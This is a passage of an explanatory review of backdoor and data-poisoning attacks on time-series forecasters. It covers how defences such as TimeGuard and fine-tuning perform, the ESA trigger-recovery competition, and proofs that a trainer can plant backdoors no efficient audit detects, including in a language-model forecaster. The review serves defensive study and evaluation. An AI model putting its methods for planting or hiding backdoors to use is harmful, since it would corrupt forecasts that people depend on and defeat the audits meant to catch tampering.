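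Mathematical work on a simpler detector also suggests that operators can limit slow poisoning. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* examines a method that flags points far from a continually updated centre of the earlier data. It finds that an unconstrained attacker can poison this method effectively, but that poisoning can become arbitrarily difficult under suitable constraints, such as limits on the attacker's share of the traffic or on the false-positive rate. A forecasting team could do something similar by limiting how much new data any one source contributes to an update. If an attacker could control several sensors together, the limit would have to apply to them as a group to guard against a backdoor.

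### Attempts to separate attacks from natural drift

No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether drift monitoring can distinguish a forecasting backdoor from natural shift. The closest evidence comes from studies of classifiers and anomaly detectors, and most of it is discouraging.

*Online AutoML* (2026) checks whether drift alarms coincide with poisoned samples in data from internet-connected devices. Its monitor, EDDM, tracks the distance between a classifier's mistakes and raises an alarm when the mistakes become more frequent. No alarms coincided with poisoned samples when the attacker changed labels, but there was a little overlap when the attacker added noise to the inputs. In one case, at a poisoning rate of 0.4, one of 24 alarms coincided with a poisoned sample, as did one of two alarms for a version of the same classifier trained to resist attacks.

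Requiring an alarm to fall exactly on a poisoned sample is strict, because EDDM needs several mistakes before it can raise an alarm, and the samples responsible may have come earlier. The rate of 0.4 is also hard to reconcile with the result. If 40% of the monitored samples had been altered at random, about ten of the 24 alarms should have fallen on one by chance, so the poison presumably made up less of that data or was unevenly spread. The paper cautions that an overlap doesn't establish that the poisoned sample caused the change in performance. Its results are therefore weak evidence about how much poisoning EDDM could detect, but they suggest that alarms don't reliably identify which samples are poisoned.

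The doctoral dissertation *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* reports a more positive result, using the drift caused by poisoned points as a sign of an attack. The defence can detect ongoing poisoning, but it makes the anomaly detector less accurate. It also relies on the poison causing noticeable drift, which is plausible when the attacker has to move the boundary of normal behaviour, but a backdoor can leave that boundary unchanged and add a rare response inside it.

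A useful test for forecasting would include both poisoning and ordinary shift in the same archive. Researchers could take PeMS traffic data from years when roads and sensors changed, poison some months with BackTime, and ask analysts or software to tell the poisoning from the ordinary shift using only the alarms. The test should include slow and steady poisoning as well as poisoning that starts abruptly, and report how many false alarms the team had to investigate for each attack it found.

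## Which backdoor defences work on forecasting models?

Drift monitors and anomaly detectors look for unusual data, whatever the cause, while backdoor defences look specifically for traces that a trigger and its target pattern leave in the training data, the model or the forecasts. Most existing defences were made for image classifiers. Nguyen and colleagues adapted 13 of them to forecasting, found that most had little effect, and built their own, TimeGuard, which they presented at ICML 2026.

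The experiments used three forecasting models (FEDformer, TimesNet and SimpleTM) on PEMS03, Weather and ETTm1, with 12 past steps to predict the next 12. The attacks included a fixed random trigger, BackTime and a forecasting version of FreqBack. Every attack used BackTime's usual poisoning rates.

### Scoring a defence

A defender wants a high triggered error, because it means the forecast didn't follow the attacker's curve. But a defence that simply wrecks the model also raises the triggered error. Nguyen and colleagues therefore combine it with the clean error in a score called FDER (forecasting defence effectiveness rating):

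gain = 1 − (triggered error without the defence / triggered error with it)

cost = 1 − (clean error without the defence / clean error with it)

FDER = (1 + gain − cost) / 2, where a negative gain or cost counts as 0

With TimeGuard, the average triggered error for BackTime on PEMS03 rises from 14.20 to 39.30, and the clean error rises from 17.61 to 18.05. The gain is 0.639 and the cost 0.024, so

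FDER = (1 + 0.639 − 0.024) / 2 ≈ 0.81

A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that doubles the triggered error without worsening ordinary forecasts scores 0.75. Negative values count as 0, so a defence is not penalised for strengthening the backdoor or rewarded for improving ordinary forecasts.

### Ten defences applied before, during or after training

Ten of the 13 defences change the training data, the training process or the finished model. These are their results against BackTime on PEMS03, averaged over the three models.

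| Approach | Defence | Clean error | Triggered error | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.61 | 14.20 | – |
| Filter samples | Spectral | 18.67 | 15.25 | 0.539 |
| Filter samples | TED | 18.61 | 13.95 | 0.495 |
| Filter samples | TED++ | 18.57 | 14.54 | 0.513 |
| Reconstruct triggers | IMS | 18.42 | 14.35 | 0.509 |
| Use training loss | ABL | 18.76 | 14.48 | 0.509 |
| Use training loss | ESTI | 19.22 | 15.90 | 0.532 |
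| Fine-tune on clean data | Fine-tuning | 18.93 | 18.20 | 0.594 |
| Fine-tune on clean data | Fine-pruning | 18.69 | 19.74 | 0.623 |
| Fine-tune on clean data | NAD | 18.58 | 18.16 | 0.600 |
| Plant a defensive backdoor | PDB | 18.97 | 22.40 | 0.639 |

The filters are used to find poisoned windows in the model's internal representation of the data, so that the team can delete them and retrain. Spectral scores how much each example differs from others with the same label. Forecasting windows have no class labels, so Nguyen and colleagues grouped them with a clustering algorithm instead. TED and TED++ track how an example's nearest neighbours change from one layer of the network to the next. All three filters helped little. Spectral's small gain comes from SimpleTM, where the triggered error rose from 9.13 to 13.97. With TimesNet, it fell slightly.

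IMS searches for small input changes that could act like the unknown trigger, then switches off the parts of the network that respond to them. On the Weather dataset, it raised the average error on inputs containing the trigger from 15.91 to 15.93.

Classifiers often learn a backdoor faster than the real task, so poisoned examples tend to have an unusually low loss (the error that training tries to reduce) early in training. ABL and ESTI both use this to find suspect examples. ABL then trains the model to unlearn them, while ESTI moves them into a separate pool. ESTI occasionally did very well. Against FreqBack on Weather, it had an FDER of 0.946 with SimpleTM, but 0.500 with FEDformer.

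Fine-tuning continues training the model on data known to be clean, in the hope of removing the backdoor. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that clean data rarely activates, and NAD uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to guide the repair. All three methods used 5% of the training windows. On PEMS03, that is about 790 windows, or less than three days of traffic if they are consecutive. The results depend heavily on the model. Fine-pruning roughly doubled FEDformer's triggered error, from 10.76 to 21.45, but TimesNet's triggered error only rose from 22.71 to 23.81, and its clean error rose by 15%.

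PDB scored best of the ten defences. The defender plants a second, harmless backdoor by adding a known trigger to training inputs and shifting the correct answers by a known amount. Once the model is in use, the software adds the same trigger to every input and subtracts the shift from the forecast. The defensive trigger is meant to overpower the attacker's. However, PDB needs clean data, and Nguyen and colleagues also gave it the length of the attacker's trigger. They note that a real defender wouldn't know this length and that PDB does much worse without it.

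### Inspecting live inputs

The other three defences check each input before anyone uses the forecast, rather than trying to repair the model. STRIP blends the input with 100 random clean windows, one at a time, and measures how much the forecasts vary. In a classifier, a trigger tends to force the same answer despite the blending, so unusually small variation is suspicious. TeCo corrupts the input in several ways, such as adding noise or smoothing it, and looks for forecasts that change much less under some kinds of corruption than others. IBD-PSC alters the model's parameters by increasing amounts and flags inputs whose forecasts hardly change.

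TeCo performed best, with an average AUROC of 0.551 over the three datasets for the random trigger and BackTime, compared with 0.46 for STRIP and 0.40 for IBD-PSC. When Nguyen and colleagues added two more attacks, TeCo's average fell to about 0.53.

Some individual results are far from chance, but in the wrong direction. For the random trigger on Weather with SimpleTM, IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.047, so it nearly always ranked triggered inputs as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing its score would have given an AUROC of 0.953. With TimesNet, however, the original score had an AUROC of 0.573. A trigger evidently changes how a forecast responds to disturbance, but the direction of the change depends on the model and the attack, and a defender has no triggered examples to learn it from.

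STRIP also transfers badly to forecasting. BackTime adds its target pattern to the last genuine reading, so blending in another window shifts the forecast up or down even when the backdoor works perfectly. The adapted STRIP then averages the variation over every channel, most of which are clean. These are plausible reasons for its failure, but the study doesn't test them separately.

For traffic forecasting, at least, the problem with the live checks is accuracy rather than speed, although Nguyen and colleagues also consider them too slow. STRIP needed 278 seconds for 200 PEMS03 inputs, compared with 2.5 seconds for forecasting alone, but that is only 1.4 seconds per forecast, and new PEMS readings arrive every five minutes.

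### Two explanations for the failures

Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of this to dilution. Even when a PEMS03 window contains BackTime's entire trigger and target pattern, only 30% of its channels have false readings, and those readings make up about 14% of its values. A defence that analyses the window as a whole is therefore analysing mostly genuine data.

The best evidence for this comes from TimeGuard. Its FDER against BackTime fell from 0.808 to 0.507 when it accepted or rejected whole windows instead of single channels. A more direct test would be to poison every channel and see whether the sample filters begin to work, but the study includes an experiment with every channel poisoned only for PDB and TimeGuard.

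Their other explanation is that poisoned and clean windows have similar training losses, which leaves ABL and ESTI little to separate them by. In the example they plot, FEDformer on Weather, the two kinds of window reach about the same loss within the first few passes through the data. Windows that contain only part of the injection are hard to forecast, which blurs the difference further. The plot covers only one model and one dataset, but both defences' poor average results are consistent with it.

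### How TimeGuard chooses what to learn from

TimeGuard intervenes during training and needs no data known to be clean. It judges each channel of each window separately. If a window contains a false pattern at sensor 12, the model can ignore its error at sensor 12 and still learn from the other 357. In the formula, m is 1 if TimeGuard currently trusts that channel of that window and 0 if it does not:

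training loss = Σ (m × forecast error) / Σ m

The model still receives the past readings of every channel, including any triggers, but the training loss counts forecast errors only in the channels that TimeGuard has marked as trusted.

To build the first trusted pool, TimeGuard trains a second model, a "backcaster", to reconstruct the past part of a window from the future part. An attacker designs a trigger to lead to the target pattern, but doesn't need to make the trigger recoverable from that pattern, so poisoned windows should be harder to reconstruct. In each channel, TimeGuard keeps the 20% of windows with the lowest reconstruction error.

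It also compares each channel's windows with one another, because an attacker who injects the same pattern many times creates near-copies. The distance between two windows is 1 − r, where r is a correlation that counts readings near the boundary between past and future most:

weight = exp(−(steps from the boundary)² / 8)

A reading two steps away has a weight of 0.61, and one six steps away has a weight of 0.01. TimeGuard averages the distance from each window to its 20 or 32 nearest neighbours and keeps the 20% of windows with the largest averages, which are the least like any others. The first pool contains the windows that pass both tests. If the tests were independent, it would hold 4% of each channel's windows, or about 630 per channel on PEMS03.

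The forecasting model trains on this small pool for ten passes through the data. Over the next 90 passes, the pool grows steadily from 20% to 50% of each channel's windows. At each update, TimeGuard sets aside the windows that most resemble those outside the pool, then admits the lowest-loss windows among the rest. By the end, it sets aside 25% to 38% of windows. At most about 21% of windows in a poisoned channel contain BackTime's trigger and at least part of its target pattern, so TimeGuard could exclude them all if the distance measure ranks them correctly.

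This last stage has the largest effect on the FDER. Against BackTime, removing the distance check during expansion lowered the FDER from 0.808 to 0.586, while removing the backcaster and the initial distance test lowered it only to 0.799. Nguyen and colleagues call both of those tests critical, but their results suggest that a team could leave them out and lose very little.

The weights suit the method to attacks like BackTime, whose target pattern begins as soon as the trigger ends. TDBA, the delayed-pattern attack described earlier, can start its target pattern up to five steps later, by which point the weight has fallen to 0.04. TimeGuard's published tests don't include TDBA.

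### Why poisoned windows resemble one another

Nguyen and colleagues support the distance test with a theorem about a simpler forecaster, which they use in place of the neural network. This forecaster averages the futures of all its training windows, giving more weight to windows whose past resembles the current input. The weight is exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the window's past and the current input, and γ controls how quickly the weight falls as d grows.

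Let x be an input with the trigger, T(x) the future that the attacker wants, and ŷ(x) the forecast. If there are N_p poisoned windows and N_b others, then

‖ŷ(x) − T(x)‖ ≤ (N_b × M × ε) / (N_p × exp(−γσ²)) + L × σ

The left side is the distance by which the attack misses. On the right, σ is the root-mean-square distance between the poisoned pasts and x. M bounds the distance between the other windows' futures and T(x), ε is the largest weight any of those windows receives, and L is how quickly the desired future changes with the input.

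When the poisoned windows are close copies of one another and of the live trigger, σ is small and so is the possible miss. Spreading the windows out increases both terms. If γσ² rises from 0 to 1, the attacker needs 2.7 times as many poisoned windows to keep the first term unchanged. Adding more doesn't reduce the second term.

The theorem shows that a tight cluster is enough for a successful attack, but not that an attack needs one. It gives only an upper limit on the miss, and the actual miss could be small even when that limit is large. The claim that successful poisoned windows tend to be close copies therefore depends on experiments. On the Weather dataset, windows in channels poisoned by BackTime had unusually close neighbours. The triggers also looked alike when plotted, even though BackTime generates a new one for each injection.

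### Is a forecast far from the target close to the truth?

A traffic authority cares how far a forecast is from the real traffic, not how far it is from the attacker's curve. Nguyen and colleagues never report the error against the real traffic when the trigger is present, so their main results don't show whether a defended forecast is accurate.

If a defence removed the backdoor and changed nothing else, the triggered error should be near the distance between a clean model's normal forecasts and the cone. Lin and colleagues' figures for clean models give a rough estimate of that distance.

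| Dataset | No defence | PDB | TimeGuard | Clean model (Lin and colleagues) | FDER, PDB | FDER, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 14.20 | 22.40 | 39.30 | 35.62 | 0.639 | 0.808 |
| Weather | 15.91 | 56.44 | 66.53 | 94.43 | 0.827 | 0.874 |
| ETTm1 | 0.81 | 1.42 | 1.44 | 2.58 | 0.648 | 0.652 |

On PEMS03, TimeGuard brings the triggered error to about the clean level. On Weather it moves the error roughly two thirds of the way there, and on ETTm1 just over a third. The comparison is loose, because Lin and colleagues used Autoformer and the newer study used SimpleTM, and the two may have scored different windows. Still, Lin and colleagues counted a triggered error of 1.41 on ETTm1 as a successful attack, and by that standard TimeGuard's 1.44 is hardly a successful defence.

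A defence can also push forecasts too far from the cone. For the random trigger on PEMS03, TimeGuard's triggered error averages 104.7 and is 173.7 for SimpleTM. A clean model's forecasts are about 36 vehicles from the cone and about 17 from real traffic, so real traffic should be at most about 53 from the cone. A forecast 174 vehicles from the cone must therefore miss real traffic by at least 120. Even if the two studies' windows differ a good deal, that forecast is useless for timing traffic lights.

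This raises FDER, since the score keeps rising as the forecast moves away from the target. The likely cause is the trigger itself, which replaces the latest four of the 12 past readings with false ones. Even a model without a backdoor may forecast badly from that input, and TimeGuard can't restore the true readings. A published plot shows a defended model partly recovering the real trend from a triggered input, but it is a single, randomly chosen example.

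Triggered error has no upper limit, so one model can also distort an average. With the random trigger on PEMS03, FEDformer and TimesNet still follow the target fairly closely under PDB, with errors of 25.8 and 20.3. SimpleTM's error of 118.0 raises the average to 54.7, which would suggest a complete defence. TimeGuard's lowest error in that comparison is 39.9, so its advantage is that it works on all three models. The headline claim that TimeGuard beats PDB by a factor of 1.96 is less informative, because it averages ratios that include errors far above the clean level.

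### What TimeGuard costs

Nguyen and colleagues state in their summary that TimeGuard keeps the clean error within 5% of the undefended model's. The average on PEMS03 fits this claim, with a rise of 2.5% for BackTime, but on ETTm1 the average rise is 14% for BackTime and 18% for FreqBack. TimeGuard and PDB also nearly tie on ETTm1. With FEDformer on that dataset, TimeGuard's FDER of 0.582 is lower than that of six of the ten older defences, including plain fine-tuning at 0.687. Fine-tuning uses clean data, so TimeGuard may not be the better choice for a team that has a little trusted history.

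A team will rarely know whether its archive is poisoned, so a defence's effect on accuracy with clean data also matters. On unpoisoned PEMS03 data, average error was 17.58 with ordinary training and 17.90 with TimeGuard, an increase of 1.8%. PDB raised it by 8%. The paper reports a maximum increase of 3.5% for TimeGuard, but its FEDformer errors, 15.68 with ordinary training and 16.70 with TimeGuard, differ by 6.5%. That is still a modest loss of accuracy for a team with good reason to distrust its data.

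Training with TimeGuard on PEMS03 took 56 minutes instead of 36, or 1.58 times as long. The overhead grows with the number of channels. On a traffic dataset with 2,352 sensors, training took 3.5 times as long as usual, a little over six hours. TimeGuard's average FDER on that dataset was 0.698, against 0.622 for PDB, but SimpleTM's clean error rose by 22% and PDB did better on that model.

### An attacker who knows the defence

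A defence that works against existing attacks may fail once attackers adapt to it, so Nguyen and colleagues modified BackTime to make its triggers easier to reconstruct backwards and its poisoned windows less alike.

| Attack on PEMS03 | Triggered error, no defence | Triggered error, TimeGuard | FDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackTime | 14.20 | 39.30 | 0.808 |
| Adapted BackTime | 15.34 | 30.58 | 0.744 |

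The adapted attack is slightly weaker on an undefended model, as the theorem would suggest, with triggered error only 8% higher. But it pulls the defended forecasts 22% closer to the target. The effect is largest for SimpleTM, where triggered error falls from 36.6 to 22.4, while TimesNet barely changes. TimeGuard still weakens the attack, though by less than the FDER of 0.744 might suggest, since the triggered error of 30.58 is below the clean reference of about 36.

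Nguyen and colleagues call this a worst case, which is too strong, because they tried only one adaptation of one attack against a defence they had built themselves. Their code is public, so other researchers can try to break the defence. Until someone seriously tries, the 0.744 is best read as an optimistic estimate of how well it would work against a determined attacker.

The TimeGuard paper also acknowledges a limit that applies even if the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. If the trigger and target pattern imitate something common in the data, such as a steady rise, poisoned and genuine windows look the same. TimeGuard must then either discard real traffic patterns or keep the poisoned windows.

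### BadTime, shifting data and language models

The appendix to the TimeGuard paper reports a test against BadTime on PEMS03, in which TimeGuard has an average FDER of 0.847 and PDB has 0.715. The TimeGuard average seems to be based on a copying error, because its scores for the three models (0.867, 0.918 and 0.756) are identical to those in the paper's FreqBack results and don't follow from the errors listed beside them. Recalculating from those errors gives an average of about 0.73, which is close to PDB's. The triggered errors are also close, at 38.1 for TimeGuard and 37.9 for PDB. TimeGuard has a lower clean error, 19.3 against 21.7, but FDER doesn't rise when a defence reduces clean error below that of the undefended model.

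The test also gives the attacker less control than BadTime normally assumes, because Nguyen and colleagues wrote the finished trigger into the dataset and let the defender train the model. If a team outsources training to an attacker, it cannot make the attacker run TimeGuard.

Distribution shift could confuse a method that compares windows from different dates. The team tested this by rescaling the PEMS03 test data, raising its level or adding a trend, with changes of up to 20%. TimeGuard's FDER stayed between 0.751 and 0.806, compared with 0.807 without any shift. (Some of the forecasting errors reported without a defence are identical for different shifts, so there may be more copying errors here.) But TimeGuard chooses its trusted windows from the training period, which was unchanged, so the experiment shows little about an archive in which roads and sensors changed over the years.

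The currency dataset, Exchange, is a better test because its 26 years of daily rates contain real shifts. On Exchange, TimeGuard averaged 0.777 and PDB averaged 0.667. TimeGuard was nearly useless when the forecasting model was TimesNet, scoring 0.518.

The appendix also has results for AutoTimes, a forecaster built on a pretrained language model. After training on a PEMS03 archive poisoned by BackTime, three versions of AutoTimes had triggered errors of about 6, less than half the average of the three main models. Language-model forecasters can therefore learn this kind of backdoor very well. TimeGuard raised the triggered error to between 32 and 34 and the clean error by no more than 4%. For the largest version, which uses LLaMA-7B, training time rose from about 14 hours to 19. All of these tests put the poison in the traffic archive, so they don't cover a backdoor already hidden in the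 downloaded language model.

TimeGuard became slightly less effective on two of the three models at horizons of 24 to 48 steps. BackTime is also weaker at those horizons, so the defence had less to remove. Even without a defence, triggered errors were above 30 at 48 steps.

### Other work on time series

E2ABL is a backdoor defence for time series classifiers that extends ABL. According to Xiang and colleagues, it adds an extra output to the network to detect possible backdoors and correct poisoned labels. In forecasting, the corrected values would have to come from another record.

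Kotowski and colleagues describe a competition on satellite data in which entrants had to reconstruct triggers from backdoored forecasting models. Nguyen and colleagues point out that entrants were given clean data and clean models of the same design, which most victims lack. They also cite TrojanScope (2026), a method for detecting backdoors in forecasting models. It deserves little weight for now because it was submitted to the ICLR conference and then withdrawn.

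### Repairing a model that someone else trained

A team that outsources training can only try to repair the model it gets back. Xiang and colleagues tested three such repairs on their own attack, BadTime, with TimesNet as the model. They gave the victim between 5% and 50% of the clean training data and measured the result as follows:

removal rate = (repaired − backdoored) / (clean − backdoored)

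Each term is a triggered error, except that the clean model is scored on inputs without a trigger. At 0% the backdoor is intact, and at 100% the repaired model's forecasts are as far from the attacker's target as a clean model's. Unlike FDER, the removal rate compares the repaired model with a clean one, so it shows when a repair falls short or overshoots. It still doesn't measure how far the forecasts are from the true values.

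| Dataset | Repair | 5% of data | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | Pruning | 34% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| ETTh1 | Fine-tuning | 52% | 65% | 81% | 89% |
| ETTh1 | Fine-pruning | 68% | 75% | 87% | 96% |
| ETTm1 | Pruning | 28% | 29% | 28% | 28% |
| ETTm1 | Fine-tuning | 18% | 29% | 57% | 86% |
| ETTm1 | Fine-pruning | 54% | 69% | 81% | 98% |
| Weather | Pruning | 13% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
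| Weather | Fine-tuning | 20% | 34% | 66% | 95% |
| Weather | Fine-pruning | 21% | 30% | 48% | 62% |

Pruning did little against BadTime, even though it removed the 90% of channels in the network's last block that clean data activated least. Xiang and colleagues explain that BadTime builds its trigger from real stretches of data, so the trigger passes through the same parts of the network as ordinary inputs, and removing the least active channels has little effect on it.

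They conclude that only fine-tuning on half the training data removes the backdoor almost entirely. Fine-tuning removed 86% to 95% of it on the three datasets. Fine-pruning removed more on ETTh1 and ETTm1 but only 62% on Weather, so their conclusion holds if a repair has to work on all three. A victim couldn't tell how well fine-pruning had worked, because ordinary forecasting accuracy doesn't show how much of the backdoor remains, and measuring the removal rate requires the trigger.

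Fine-tuning on small amounts of clean data left much of the backdoor in place. On ETTh1, fine-tuning with 5% of the data removed about half of it, raising the triggered error from 0.34 to roughly 0.57, compared with 0.78 for a clean model. Nguyen and colleagues also got weak results from fine-tuning TimesNet with 5% of the windows.

In BadTime's scenario, the victim still has a clean archive but outsourced the training because it lacked computing power. Xiang and colleagues note that fine-tuning on half the data repeats a large part of that training. With the same computing power, the victim may do better to train a smaller model in-house, which would never have contained the backdoor. If the archive itself is poisoned, fine-tuning on half of PEMS03's training period would require about 27 days of traffic data that the team can show to be genuine.

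## Can an auditor recover the trigger from a trained model?

An auditor who could recover the trigger from the model alone could check whether a repair had worked, screen live inputs for the trigger and start investigating where it came from. The European Space Agency (ESA) asked competitors to recover triggers in the Trojan Horse Hunt, a public competition that ran on the data-science platform Kaggle from 29 May to 29 August 2025. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's design and results.

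### Forty-five models of one satellite

Spacecraft operators have to retrain their telemetry forecasters as space conditions and mission phases change. The organisers imagined an auditor who must approve an updated model but can't see the data behind the update, perhaps because a subcontractor trained the model or the training took place on board the spacecraft.

The competition's organisers expected an auditor to struggle even with access to the data. They thought a trigger was hard to spot by eye, with simple statistics or with anomaly detection, and that performance monitoring wouldn't help because the model behaves almost like a clean one until the trigger arrives. This was a premise of the competition, not one of its findings. The organisers' poison might have been fairly easy to find in the data, since it consisted of identical copies of the trigger at regular intervals. Splitting the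 record into blocks one interval long and averaging them together would probably have made the trigger stand out.

Contestants received 14 years of telemetry from three channels, averaged into 736,417 ten-minute steps. They also received a clean model trained on this record and 45 fine-tuned copies of that model. All were N-HiTS models, neural networks that combine forecasts made at several time scales. Each takes in 400 steps, a little under three days, and forecasts the next 400. Each trigger is defined over 75 steps, or 12.5 hours, in all three channels, so contestants had to recover 225 numbers, many of them zero if the trigger affects only one or two channels.

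To plant a trigger, the organisers added it to the signal once every 400 steps or so over a thirtieth of the record, which comes to some 50 to 60 copies. They then fine-tuned the clean model on this stretch and an equally long clean one. Most windows in the poisoned stretch had one copy in the past and another in the future, so the model learned to answer a trigger with a copy of it. If T is the trigger,

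forecast from an ordinary input ≈ clean model's forecast

forecast from an input with T added ≈ clean model's forecast + T

The organisers stopped fine-tuning once the response was strong enough, discarded triggers that the model wouldn't learn properly, and checked that the clean model didn't react to the rest. They warn that an attacker could use such a backdoor to make a model predict the same event again and again, which at worst could send a spacecraft into repeated safe-mode cycles.

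### The baseline and the score

The organisers adapted their baseline from Neural Cleanse (2019), a defence that searches for the smallest change that pushes images into a given class. A forecaster has no classes, so the baseline instead looks for an added segment δ that changes the forecast a lot and reappears in it. It minimises

loss(δ) = −1.5 × D(δ) + 2 × R(δ) − 0.5 × ‖δ‖

D is the absolute difference between the forecasts with and without δ, R is the absolute difference between the input containing δ and the forecast from that input, and ‖δ‖ is the size of δ. The last term favors large segments because the search could otherwise return an empty trigger, whereas Neural Cleanse favors small ones. R is probably a weak point because it compares the forecast with the whole input, so ordinary differences between past and future telemetry count against a correct δ.

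The competition scored each reconstruction by its normalised error:

error = average over 225 values of min(|true − recovered| / range, 1)

The range is the spread of the true trigger's values, counting zero as one of them. This score makes poor answers look better than they are. Trigger 18, for instance, is a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.05 in one channel. An answer of all zeros is off by an average of 32% of the range in that channel but exactly right in the other two, so it scores 0.106. The useful comparison is therefore with the all-zero answer's score. The final scores below cover 30 of the models; the other 15 were used for the public ranking during the competition.

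| Answer | Error | Reduction from all zeros | Running time, 45 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.173 | – | – |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 13% | 42 minutes |
| Widely copied public notebook | 0.098 | 43% | 7 hours 9 minutes |
| Third place, Shotte | 0.057 | 67% | not published |
| Second place, ESA Sports | 0.051 | 70% | 1 hour 2 minutes |
| First place, AmbrosM | 0.044 | 74% | 13 hours 7 minutes |

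Of the 217 teams, only half beat the all-zero answer and about a third beat the baseline, many of them by reusing the public notebook. Fourteen teams improved on that notebook. Even the winning score of 0.044 leaves visible errors. If a trigger is in a single channel and the other two channels are correct, that score corresponds to an average error of 13% of the trigger's range in that channel.

### How the winners searched

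Ambros Marzetta, who won, began with 35 simple shapes such as steps, oscillations and square waves, and tried them in different combinations of channels. His program then stretched, shifted and smoothed the most promising candidate before refining it by gradient descent, which makes many small changes that each improve a score. He maximised

‖change in forecast‖ / (‖change in forecast − δ‖^1.3 + 0.0001)

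The change is the difference between the suspect model's forecasts with and without δ. The ratio is high when δ has a strong effect and the model reproduces δ accurately. Unlike the baseline's R, the ratio removes the ordinary signal from the comparison. Marzetta also fed the change back in as the next candidate. A model that copies its trigger should return the true trigger unchanged, so repeating this step can move a nearly correct candidate closer to the true trigger.

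ESA Sports started with 100 candidate triggers, which competed, combined and mutated over 50 generations. In each generation, the team used gradient descent to improve the best fifth. Both teams tested candidates at several positions in the input, which the organisers say made the reconstructions significantly more accurate.

Every top entry also set channels without a clear response to zero. Channel selection may help explain why trigger reconstruction did so little in the comparison of 13 defences. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that searching all channels at once blurred the result there. Three channels allow only seven combinations, but on PEMS03 an auditor would have to find BackTime's 107 sensors among 358. Testing them one at a time might miss a trigger that works only when many sensors carry it.

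### Which triggers were hard to recover

Trigger 31, a square wave in two channels, was the hardest to recover. Marzetta's reconstruction was the best, with an error of 0.043 and slightly rounded corners. ESA Sports smoothed the wave until it looked like a sine, and Shotte found the right shape but made it much too small.

Trigger 20 is a wavelet, a burst of ripples that swells and fades. The top three teams all recovered its general shape but not its exact position, partly because the poisoned model also reacted to copies shifted slightly in time. An error in position lowers a team's score in a competition but would matter less in an audit, because an auditor could still identify the pattern from a shifted copy.

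The organisers randomly generated trigger 19 as a rapid oscillation that nobody could guess from a list of familiar shapes. Only a few top teams recovered it accurately, and only in their later submissions. ESA Sports lost much of it by filtering out rapid changes. The best reconstruction had an error of 0.007, which is the strongest evidence that these methods can recover a pattern rather than match a plausible guess.

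Model 37 had no backdoor. The organisers included it as a control, although they had told contestants that every model contained a trigger. Marzetta's search stopped without producing one, while ESA Sports entered zeros by hand after their method repeatedly failed to settle on an answer. 170 teams got a perfect score on this model, but a blank answer would have earned one too. An auditor would need to know a search's false-alarm rate before rejecting an update because the search had found an apparent trigger, and a single clean model can't establish that rate.

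### What a real auditor wouldn't know

Contestants knew the length of the trigger and that the forecast would repeat it. They also had an example of a trigger, and Marzetta used its size to set the scale of his starting shapes. The hidden triggers were about as large as the signal's range, whereas BackTime keeps its triggers small.

The clean reference model seems to have mattered less. The two best teams' objectives compare the suspect model's forecasts with one another and don't use the reference. Kotowski and colleagues had expected some leading entries to compare the weights of the clean and poisoned models, but all seven top entries with published details relied on searching for inputs. A reference would still help an auditor interpret the result. A clean forecaster of a repeating signal may well echo some features of its input, and without an earlier model it is hard to tell whether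 such an echo is new.

The biggest advantage in the competition was that the forecast copied the trigger. BackTime's trigger is a small wobble, and it produces a hump that looks nothing like it. The true trigger would therefore score poorly on Marzetta's ratio, and feeding the response back in would replace the wobble with the hump. An auditor could instead look for a segment that changes the forecast in the same way whatever the rest of the input contains, but the competition didn't test this. BackTime's triggers also vary with the readings before them, and Liu and colleagues' delayed patterns would add unknown start times.

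The organisers acknowledge that the winning methods scale poorly to unknown trigger lengths and delays. For future competitions, they recommend backdoors made with BackTime or BadTime, several triggers in one model, and limits on computing time. Marzetta's method took about 17 minutes per model, which is short enough to audit a satellite forecaster before an update. The audit would take longer if the auditor had to repeat the search for every plausible length, delay and group of channels.

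### When the pattern is legitimate

Suppose an audit recovers a twelve-hour pulse that the model expects to recur in two channels. Somebody may have planted it, or the spacecraft may have received a new sequence of commands during the update period that really did affect later telemetry, which a good model should have learned. When announcing the competition, Kotowski and colleagues gave this ambiguity as a reason to recover the pattern itself instead of only reporting that a model is suspicious.

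An engineer can compare the pattern with the mission's command log and check whether the predicted response followed. A match would suggest that the model learned a real relationship. If nothing in the log explains the pattern, tampering is more likely, though natural drift or a faulty instrument could also be the cause.

### Backdoors that no audit can find

The competition's triggers were recoverable partly because almost-correct candidates also affected the forecast, so a search could refine them. An attacker who trains the model can prevent almost-correct candidates from having this effect. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient audit could find, assuming, as is standard in cryptography, that computers can't solve certain problems in a reasonable time.

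One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The attacker adds a check to the network that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. A valid signature lets the attacker override the model's output. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even with access to the weights. A search like Marzetta's would fail because an almost-correct signature has no effect. An auditor might still notice the added check in the network, since this construction isn't designed to hide it.

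Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The proof covers only models with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker runs the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. In the main version, distinguishing the backdoored model from an untampered one would require solving a lattice problem of the kind that underlies encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

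These theorems are about classifiers. The signature construction should extend to forecasting, because a network can override a forecast as easily as a class, but the published proof doesn't cover it. On a live sensor feed, rounding or missing readings could spoil a signature, although Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes would make the backdoor less brittle. The proof about hidden weights doesn't apply to N-HiTS, TimesNet or other forecasters that learn all their layers from data. Neither result shows that the backdoors in the competition or those made with BackTime and BadTime are undetectable.

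The theorems rule out a general test that could certify any model from an untrusted trainer. If an audit finds no trigger, the model may be clean or may contain a backdoor that the auditor's method cannot detect. Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either, because the same paper proves that a trainer can rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent no longer changes it. However, a client who checked the weights during fine-tuning would see that they never changed, which would be a clear warning.

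### Attackers who can only poison the data

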